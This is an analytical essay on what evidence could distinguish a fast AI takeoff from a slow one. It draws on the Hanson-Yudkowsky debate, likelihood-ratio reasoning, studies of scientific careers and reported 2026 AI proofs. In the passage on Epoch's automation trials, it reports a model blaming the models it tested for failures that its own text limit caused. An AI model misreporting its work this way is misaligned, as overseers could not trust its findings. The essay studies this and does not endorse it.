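# Evidence That Would Distinguish a Fast AI Takeoff from a Slow One

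## The dispute over takeoff speed and four proposed tests

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it will last. Some expect weeks or months, starting in a world that AI has not yet changed much. Others expect years, with AI visibly changing the economy at each stage.

Takeoff speed affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, researchers could test systems slightly below human ability, and governments would notice that something large was under way. In a fast one, as the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, safety methods would have to be ready in advance, with no chance to learn from mistakes. Much of the argument has consisted of analogies. Those who expect a slow takeoff cite the Industrial Revolution, and those who expect a fast one cite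 the step from chimpanzees to humans. Since each side can find analogies that support it, it seems worth asking what a person could observe before any takeoff that would show which kind to expect.

### Speed, smoothness and spread

Takeoff is separate from timelines, which concern when advanced AI will arrive. Someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away but will surpass humanity within a month of arriving, or that it is nearly here but will improve gradually. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter from an AI safety textbook, makes this distinction and then divides takeoff into several questions. People often confuse three of them: how fast AI improves, how smoothly it improves, and how widely the gains spread among companies, countries and AI systems.

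In current usage, a fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, usually with little transformation of the economy beforehand, and a slow takeoff lasts years. Older literature uses these terms differently. AI Impacts, a research group, cites the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom would therefore call a two-year takeoff moderate, while most people writing now would call it slow.

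Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known defender of the slow view, proposed a sharper test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The four-year doubling must finish first because any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling also at least double output, so nearly every takeoff would otherwise count as slow. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. World output now grows by a little under 3 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 25 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

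Progress is smooth when it follows its earlier trend. A discontinuity is a jump well above that trend, such as the leap in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. A smooth trend can still be very fast, and may not feel gradual to people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts near zero and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about improved benchmark scores. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

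Many writers say "slow" when they mean "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a jumpy one. If useful AI arrives early and in stages, each stage can help build the next, whereas a sudden breakthrough might come only after a long wait.

The remaining question is how widely the gains are spread. At one extreme, a single AI system or company pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch up; at the other, many advance roughly together. Speed affects this, since a six-month lead matters little if takeoff lasts ten years but may be decisive if it lasts six weeks. Still, the world economy could accelerate sharply with no single firm in front, and one firm could lead for years during a slow takeoff.

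### From the 2008 debate to a list of tests

The best-known argument on the subject combined these questions from the start. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the material. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", nicknamed "FOOM", over weeks or hours, mainly because an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would use each improvement to find the next one. He thought this feedback loop would either fizzle out or explode, with very little in between. Hanson answered that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so one small team was unlikely to outrun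 the rest of the world. He said the last three great accelerations were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the gains spread more evenly with each.

Yudkowsky noticed at the time that most critics objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson has agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, though people tend to remember him as arguing for a slow takeoff. The two men estimated the probability of a narrower claim, that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky at more than 10 per cent.

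The argument resumed in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying human games and became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence against Hanson. He argued that needing the kind of knowledge humans had built up over centuries of Go was supposed to hold a machine back, yet the program had done better without it. A single laboratory had pulled ahead with a fairly simple design, without a large market of suppliers contributing parts. Computer Go had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without self-improving AI. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed game, well suited to a program that learns by playing itself, and that AlphaGo was nowhere near a general intelligence.

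Hanson replied on the discussion site LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had reposted the piece. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and nobody had claimed that there were no more to find. Hanson thought general ability would require complicated combinations of many such tools, so one more was little evidence either way. Several readers thought this too dismissive, including one who considered the program weak but real evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

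Another reader then put a question to Hanson and anyone who agreed with him: what evidence could they imagine that would convince them AI would go FOOM? One answer named a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Both of those bear on Hanson's point about complexity. A commenter who professed to be unsure about takeoff speed took a different line and listed four findings, mostly about how people learn and do research:

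1. Making paradigm shifts is a general skill. A paradigm shift is a change in the basic concepts and methods of a field, as opposed to progress within them. If certain people can bring such changes about in one field after another, and do not simply happen to be in the right place at the right time, then a machine might acquire the same skill and use it repeatedly on AI research itself.

2. People's abilities at economically important tasks differ mainly through trial-and-error learning, and less through how much they draw on the culture that humanity has built up. A machine that could practise at enormous speed might then pass human experts without first having to take in everything that society knows.

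3. Computers need significantly less information than people do to find patterns in research. Machines with this advantage, which researchers call greater sample efficiency, could reach conclusions from existing results that human scientists would reach only after years of further experiments.

4. The speed of human thought is a serious bottleneck in important research, to the point of taking up 90 per cent of the time. If so, a machine that thought far faster than a person, with everything else unchanged, could finish a ten-year project in little more than a year.

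The commenter thought research on paradigm shifts would probably be hard to get, and did not know how large the computers' advantage in finding patterns would need to be. The list ended with a remark about trying to think of more.

It came fairly directly from the argument about Go. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, an anonymous reader had already tried to estimate how much AlphaGo Zero learned from each game compared with humanity as a whole, and had suggested studying how much human players improve by playing and how much by reading and discussing strategy. In the second and third findings, the commenter applies the same two ideas to economically important work.

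### What makes a finding diagnostic

Each item on the list comes with a story about how it would lead to a fast takeoff. But a plausible story isn't enough to make a finding useful as evidence. If people who expect a slow takeoff can explain the same finding equally well, observing it gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

The standard way to make this precise is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For takeoff speed,

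likelihood ratio = P(finding | fast takeoff) ÷ P(finding | slow takeoff)

where P(finding | fast takeoff) means the probability of seeing the finding if the takeoff is going to be fast. A person starts with some odds on a fast takeoff, multiplies them by the ratio, and gets the new odds. A ratio well above 1 favours a fast takeoff, a ratio well below 1 favours a slow one, and a ratio near 1 leaves things where they were.

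A reader who thinks there is a one in three chance of a fast takeoff puts the odds at 1:2. (Christiano gives about the same figure, though he is the leading voice on the slow side.) Suppose a study could show that thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time in important research. The reader judges, to use invented numbers, that this result has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the world is heading for a fast takeoff and a 20 per cent chance if it is heading for a slow one. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. If the study does find this, the odds rise from 1:2 to 3:2, and the reader's probability of a fast takeoff rises from 33 to 60 per cent.

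The study might also produce a negative result, which has a 40 per cent chance in the fast world and an 80 per cent chance in the slow one. Its ratio is therefore one half, and the reader's probability of a fast takeoff falls to 20 per cent. Anyone who would count a positive result as evidence for a fast takeoff must count a negative one as evidence against it, and the more confidently they expected a positive result, the more a negative one should lower their probability.

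The table below sets this study beside two other findings, also with made-up numbers, for the same reader.

| Invented finding | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast takeoff if it appears | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes 90 per cent of research time | 60% | 20% | 3 | 60% | 20% |
| AI beats people at another board game | 95% | 95% | 1 | 33% | 33% |
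| AI becomes more useful to scientists | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 35% | 5% |

Both sides fully expected another victory at a board game, so even an impressive one would change nobody's mind. They also expected AI to become more useful to scientists, so seeing that happen would change hardly anyone's mind. But if AI stopped becoming more useful to scientists, that would be strong evidence against a fast takeoff.

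Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much more likely AlphaGo Zero's success was under Yudkowsky's view than under Hanson's. Hanson put the ratio close to 1, since his view that people keep discovering good tools predicts that they will discover another. Yudkowsky put it well above 1. He also admitted to having lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, which is consistent with claiming the result as support, because a result can favour one view over another even if it was unlikely under both. If an event had a 5 per cent chance under one view and a 1 per cent chance under its rival, it favours the first by five to one.

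A commenter in the LessWrong thread raised a subtler problem, comparing AI breakthroughs to terrorist attacks. A large attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but each day without one is slight evidence that they are becoming rarer, and taken together the days may show no change. Similarly, a person who updates on each striking AI result but ignores the months without one will drift towards expecting a fast takeoff, whatever the truth is.

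*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions the two men made in their debate, uses the same reasoning without the arithmetic. It scores each prediction against the man whose followers would have been more surprised by the outcome. Yudkowsky clearly wins on Cyc, a project to build an intelligent system by entering facts about the world by hand, which he thought hopeless and Hanson thought promising. Yudkowsky was also right to expect machine learning to get ahead of emulations, which are simulations of scanned human brains, but he gets only a little credit because both men gave such wide ranges of dates. Overall, Hanson comes out slightly ahead, partly because improvements to one AI system turned out to carry over easily to others. These predictions were all about what would happen before a takeoff, so the score is at best indirect evidence about the takeoff itself.

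Likelihood ratios also show roughly how much evidence it would take to bring the two sides together. Raising a probability from 1 per cent to 10 per cent moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, which takes a likelihood ratio of 11. Hanson would need at least that much evidence to reach Yudkowsky's figure for the sudden rise of a single AI. One finding with a ratio of 3 would fall well short, though several together could be enough. Two independent findings with ratios of 3 have a combined ratio of 9, but if the second mostly follows from the first, the combined ratio is hardly more than 3. The commenter's second and third findings both concern how much a learner can get out of its own experience, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would probably overstate the evidence.

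Another difficulty is that most of the list concerns people. Even if researchers proved that some scientists have a general talent for paradigm shifts, a fast takeoff would follow only if machines could acquire that talent too, and soon after reaching human level in other respects. Each extra step like this moves the ratio closer to 1, because the finding could be true even if the next step fails. Only the comparison of computers with people at finding patterns is directly about machines.

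A finding may also count against some versions of the slow view but not others. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will help to build better AI and that this will lead to runaway growth. But he expects that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have changed a good deal by then. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore does little to distinguish their views. Evidence of how large the speed-up is while AI is still mediocre at improving itself would do more.

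## Is making conceptual breakthroughs a general skill?

The first finding on the commenter's list was that making paradigm shifts is a general skill. If it is, the owner of one machine with that skill could run a copy in every field at once, because software is easy to copy. If breakthroughs mostly come to able people who happen to work in a field that is ready for one, copies would add less, because most of them would be working in fields that weren't ready or looking for the same thing as everyone else.

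Researchers can fairly easily find out whether some scientists succeed repeatedly, but it is much harder to tell whether those scientists would have succeeded in another field, or how much they owe to luck and generous funding. Direct evidence from machines has also been available since 2026, and it probably deserves more weight.

### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm shift

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, popularized the term "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the sense that matters here, a paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field share. It determines which questions they think are worth asking and which answers they accept. Most research is what Kuhn called normal science, which solves puzzles within a paradigm. When results don't fit, scientists usually set these anomalies aside or adjust the theory slightly.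 If anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis in which scientists begin to doubt assumptions they had never thought about, and a rival framework may replace the paradigm.

Special relativity is a standard example of a conceptual breakthrough. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, but Maxwell's equations gave light a single fixed speed, and experiments found no trace of the "ether" through which light was supposed to travel. Most physicists looked for an explanation that kept the usual idea of time, but Einstein dropped the assumption that time runs the same for everyone.

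Kuhn's account of scientific crises gives some support to both sides. Nobody can bring about a crisis just by being clever, which favours the right-place-right-time view. But many physicists knew about the same anomalies and very few got anywhere near relativity, which suggests that skill matters too. Kuhn also remarked that the inventors of new paradigms were almost always very young or very new to the field. If being new is what counts, it's an unusual kind of skill, because people lose it with experience, and a machine that has read a field's entire literature would probably lack it too.

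### Simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently thought of natural selection. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) and argued that once the groundwork exists, somebody will make the discovery. Robert Merton, another sociologist, studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber and reported the results in 1961.

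Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 that pure chance would produce a very similar pattern. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. If m is the average number of people per apple, the share of apples that exactly k people reach for is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is 1. The results are surprisingly close to Merton's counts:

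| Independent discoverers | Cases in Merton's list | Expected from 1,000 apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |

By the same formula, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, and only one person reaches for each of another 368. More than a third of the possible discoveries go unmade, and 58 per cent of those made have a single discoverer. So "inevitable" is too strong, at least over any short period.

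Price's model also gives a rough idea of how much copies would add. With one searcher per apple, people find 63 per cent of the apples, and with ten they find practically all of them. Ten times the workforce therefore yields only about 1.6 times the discoveries, which quantifies the right-time view. The model's obvious weakness is that it has a fixed stock of apples, whereas in science one discovery makes others possible. A large workforce that quickly made the available discoveries would also reach the next ones sooner.

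Merton thought individual talent mattered despite simultaneous discovery. In about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers, he and Barber found at least 32 discoveries that some 30 other scientists had also made between them. On this view, a genius does the work of many ordinary researchers, even if others would eventually have made each discovery. A machine as productive as Kelvin could therefore make takeoff faster by finding things sooner, even if it found nothing that humanity would have missed.

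The lists probably undercount simultaneous discoveries, because historians collect famous cases and a scientist who learns that someone else got there first will often drop the project and leave no record. But some entries may not be the same discovery. Kuhn studied twelve people whom historians credit with some part in discovering the conservation of energy, and found that they had said rather different things. Kelvin also had a professorship, a laboratory and excellent connections for half a century, and it's hard to know how many discoveries an equally able person without those advantages would have made.

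### Skill and luck over a career

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate the person from the luck in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, which appeared in *Science* in 2016. They took 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and counted the citations that each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper turned out to be equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of papers. That looks like luck. Yet some physicists' papers did consistently better than others', which luck alone would not explain. The team therefore proposed a simple model:

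c = Q × p

where c is the number of citations a paper receives, Q is a factor that belongs to the scientist and stays the same for a whole career, and p is the luck of the particular paper, which every scientist draws from the same distribution. To estimate Q, one averages the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtracts the average that luck alone would give. *Author Impact* (2020), a survey of ways to measure researchers, writes this as

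Q = exp(⟨log c⟩ − μ)

where ⟨log c⟩ is the scientist's average and μ is the average of log p. The full model, which *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) also fits to careers outside science, has a third variable for the number of works a person produces.

Among the physicists Sinatra studied, luck varied much more than Q. A paper whose luck was one standard deviation above average received about 2.6 times as many citations as a typical one, while a scientist whose Q was one standard deviation above average received about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. Still, the advantage from Q accumulates because it applies to every paper a scientist writes, and Q predicted later citations and even prizes fairly well.

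The model only requires Q to be a stable difference between people, which money can produce as well as talent. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had given both groups nearly identical scores, but over the next eight years the winners collected more than twice as much funding. Citations are also a poor measure of quality. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites evidence that researchers copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers, based on how misprints spread between reference lists. It argues that an extended model of random copying could produce scientists with a high Q even if none of them were better than the rest.

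Success also seems less steady than a constant Q suggests. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) examined about 20,000 scientists, along with thousands of artists and film directors, and found that people's best works tend to cluster. Around 90 per cent of the scientists had at least one such streak, but usually only one, and it lasted a little under four years on average. They didn't publish more than usual during it. The Q-model misses these streaks because it was built to compare people, while the hot-streak model also follows changes within a career. A single streak at an unpredictable time looks more like someone finding a productive idea and developing it than like a skill they could use at will. Some of the same researchers later found that streaks tend to begin when a person has tried several topics and then settles on one, so perhaps some of the skill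 lies in searching and knowing when to stop.

Even if Q measured only ability, it would mostly measure ability in one field. Highly cited papers are also rarely paradigm shifts. Many of the most-cited papers in science describe useful laboratory methods.

### Breakthroughs in more than one field

People who changed several fields would be the best evidence that making breakthroughs is a general skill. John von Neumann did fundamental work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computing. Herbert Simon won both the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and the Nobel Prize in economics. But such people are famous partly because they are rare, and nobody keeps a list of the brilliant scientists who moved to a new field and achieved nothing there. Von Neumann and Simon also worked when computing was new and most of its basic ideas had yet to be discovered.

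Nobel prizes make a slightly fairer sample, since there is a complete list of winners. Of more than 600 science laureates, four have won two science prizes. Marie Curie is the only one who won in two different sciences, and both prizes were for work on radioactivity. John Bardeen won twice in physics, for the transistor and for the theory of superconductivity, which both concern how electrons behave in solids. This suggests that some people can repeat a breakthrough, but usually only in a related area. The pattern may also reflect cautious committees, or the decades it can take to win a second prize.

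Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) provide much better data in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. For millions of papers, they measured how far each one departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their papers had. Researchers might move because their old work was going badly, which would exaggerate the effect. But the same drop in impact appeared among scientists who switched to studying COVID-19, when the pandemic gave them an outside reason to move.

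So for people, the evidence supports a modest, lasting personal advantage, with little sign that it carries over to distant fields. That counts somewhat against the commenter's first finding, but it may matter less for machines. A person who changes fields has to spend years learning the new one, which could explain most of the penalty, whereas a language model is trained on literature from many fields before anyone gives it a problem. Outsiders can also do well when they get the chance. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that when a star life scientist died unexpectedly, outsiders moved into the subfield and wrote a disproportionate share of its highly cited papers.

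### What was new in the AI proofs

Mathematics now provides a fairly direct test of whether one machine can work across fields. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 major open problems, all produced by one unreleased model. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) sorts part of the release into theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic, probability and several other subjects. No human mathematician has ever had that range. But the model solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

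Solving open problems in many fields may only require applying known methods very well, so the question is whether any of the proofs needed new concepts. The best-known result in the release, on the Unique Games Conjecture, is a good place to check. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002, is about satisfying many constraints at once. An example is colouring a map where each border has a rule that allows exactly one colour on one side for each colour on the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one region settles the rest. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. Specifically, he conjectured that no efficient method can distinguish maps where 99 per cent of the rules can hold together from maps where at most 1 per cent can, unless a very large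 family of other hard problems also has efficient solutions.

Proofs of this kind usually take a problem already known to be hard and translate it into a map. The translation needs a code, which writes each value as a long string so that checking a few positions will reveal an error. Researchers had lacked the right code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she described a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the codes that researchers had been using. She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, and thought there might still be a proof with a more natural code.

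This is real invention, according to an expert with every reason to look for precedents, but in Kuhn's terms it is normal science of a very high order. Khot had supplied the question, and the field had long known that a better code might answer it. People were also making progress in the same way at the same time, as in the simultaneous discoveries that Ogburn and Thomas listed. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof, and rushed out a result with two doctoral students. According to 虎嗅's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they had proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, also by constructing a new error-correcting code.

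A second case came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant had posed this problem in the late 1970s as an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the question whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It concerns two quantities that one can work out from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, each taking one entry from every row and column, with minus signs on half of them. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that additions and multiplications give no fast way to compute the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

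2^(a × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant a, which eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker.

Mathematicians had built a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, largely around this problem, but Anthropic's proof uses almost none of its mathematics. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a tool from Volker Strassen, then settles one by an argument about matrix rank and the other by diagonalization. Diagonalization is a nineteenth-century technique for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both companies' proofs as a difficult "compression" step followed by diagonalization. The techniques were therefore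 mostly familiar, but combining them in a new way succeeded where a framework that experts had worked on for two decades had not. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher cited in 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), thought the result went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

The two proofs appeared about four hours apart and share some of their ideas. The timing might mean little, since one company could have published early because it knew what the other had. But the similar methods came from separate systems, which suggests a limit on how much running more copies can help. If models trained on the same literature tend to produce the same ideas, running a million of them gives far fewer than a million independent chances at a breakthrough.

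An earlier result, from May 2026, drew more heavily on known ideas. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. In the same article, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Kuhn's newcomers did roughly the same thing as the model when they brought tools from one field to another without sharing the local experts' assumptions, and a system trained on the literature of every field can do this between any two of them.

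### Research without a problem to solve

Mathematicians had agreed for decades that their problems were worth solving. AI systems perform worse when they have to decide for themselves what to investigate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and analysing data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to stay with their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the important findings.

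In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in which the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study in which it allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models, when its own text limit had caused them. Telling an interesting anomaly from a fault in the equipment is a large part of what Kuhn's revolutionaries had to do.

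These tasks come from one organisation, whose staff wrote the standard and may recognise good work most easily when it resembles their own. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Chenglei Si and colleagues, 2024) made a controlled comparison between research proposals by 49 experts in language processing, who wrote one each, and proposals by a language model on the same topics. The team put all the proposals into a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones the model had written. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the human ideas, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

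Writing a proposal that sounds original seems to be easier than having an idea that works. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers scored the finished projects, scores for the machine's ideas had fallen significantly more from the proposal stage than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The machine's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures, though there were too few projects to establish that they were better.

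Two other findings from this period help explain why. Si's team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, and the experts judged that 24 per cent paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers who don't know the source will think such an idea is new.

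All these studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Such a system could discard its own bad ideas before anyone spends 100 hours on them. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment, with human researchers carrying out the ideas, on a model from late 2026. This would be well worth doing because Epoch's results suggest that some of the old weakness remains.

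Chris Lu and colleagues took the process furthest, in a paper published in *Nature* in March 2026. Their system, the AI Scientist, came up with ideas, wrote and ran the code for its experiments, and wrote up the results. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which. One manuscript scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. This was an impressive demonstration that a machine could complete every stage of a research project, but it is weak evidence of conceptual breakthroughs. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, people chose which three manuscripts to send, and the successful one reported that a modest change to the training of neural networks had failed to help.

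### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of general intelligence that directly targets paradigm shifts. The test is to train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 虎嗅's essay *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) discusses another version, in which the model's knowledge stops in 1901 and it has to find special relativity.

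Tom Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher, thinks current language models would fail. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction works out a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, and nobody can deduce a theory's axioms, because deduction starts from them. General relativity must therefore have come from abduction, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for it. A model could perhaps work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them, but it couldn't find the assumptions itself.

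The argument explains well why general relativity was hard to discover. Its claim that language models cannot in principle make such a leap looks weaker after the autumn's proofs. Nobody could deduce the new code in the Unique Games proof from earlier codes either, so it had to be proposed before it could be checked. But mathematics allows an immediate check on each guess, and physics in 1911 had nothing like that.

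A few people have built models along Hassabis's lines. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model only on texts from before 1900. He then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested, in response to the photoelectric effect, that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the physics writing of the period.

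Another group, including the computer scientist Nick Levine, trained a model on texts from before 1930 and ran into a different problem. Old documents often carry wrong dates, and later material gets mixed in during scanning, so the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. A success by such a model would prove little until someone had ruled out these leaks.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a model trained only on that text will be weak at everything, including tasks that ordinary models do easily. It might therefore fail to discover relativity for reasons unrelated to paradigm shifts. The hints are also a problem, because Hla's model received the lift thought experiment from a person who knew where it led, and recognizing that this situation was important was a large part of Einstein's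 achievement.

The difficulty of the test depends on the training cut-off date. Einstein had the key idea, that a person in free fall feels no gravity, in 1907, and by 1911 he had published it along with a prediction that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would therefore already have the question and half of the framework, and would still have to find the right mathematics. David Hilbert, who had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory, reached essentially the same equations at almost the same time in 1915. A 1906 cut-off would be a much stricter test of whether a model can start a paradigm shift.

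### Choosing the question

Most of the evidence from machines is consistent with a division between solving a given problem and choosing which problem to solve. Khot and Valiant chose the questions that the AI systems answered. Even in recent work where the AI did nearly all the thinking, people often chose the problem. Aaronson mentions an algorithm for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, whose human authors credit AI with the main ideas. The problem it solved had been famous for decades. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is very enthusiastic about the November results but notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

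Fortnow doubts that this will change soon for P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he argues that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. A month later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compared using language models on it to having many cavemen work together to reach the Moon. His point is that copies add little when the groundwork is missing. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, and that nobody could be confident about what human mathematicians would fail to prove in hundreds of years. The reader's argument seems stronger, because a large enough workforce can also lay the groundwork. Fortnow also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years. Still, if a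 machine does solve P versus NP soon, the proof will be interesting mainly for how much new theory the machine had to build.

The finding that one system can solve hard, well-posed problems in dozens of fields was much more likely if Yudkowsky was right about general methods than if Hanson was right that broad ability requires a great many specialised tools. A likelihood ratio of 3 or more seems fair. The ratio between a fast takeoff and the slow one that Christiano describes is much closer to 1, since Christiano also expected AI to become very good at research, with large effects on the world along the way. The studies of human careers were a way of guessing what machines might be able to do, and they add very little to either comparison now that people can test the machines.

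Stronger evidence for a fast takeoff would be an AI system that repeatedly chose new questions or frameworks in several unrelated fields and turned out to be right. No system has done this yet. The lack of this skill might slow a takeoff less than one would expect, because much of AI research consists of well-posed problems. For example, getting the same performance from less computing power is a clear, measurable goal that an AI can pursue without asking a new kind of question. The skill will matter much more if better AI eventually requires a new paradigm.

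## Does ability come from individual learning or accumulated culture?

A new engineer learns part of the job by trial and error and part of it from textbooks, teachers and colleagues. If trial and error explains most of the differences between people in valuable work, as in the commenter's second finding, a machine that practised very fast might overtake everyone by itself. If inherited knowledge matters more, the machine must first absorb that knowledge or rebuild it. Rebuilding it could be slow, because much of it came from centuries of failed attempts.

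### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero rebuilt a body of human knowledge in three days. Earlier versions of the program began by imitating expert games, but this one began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. That is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with five steps:

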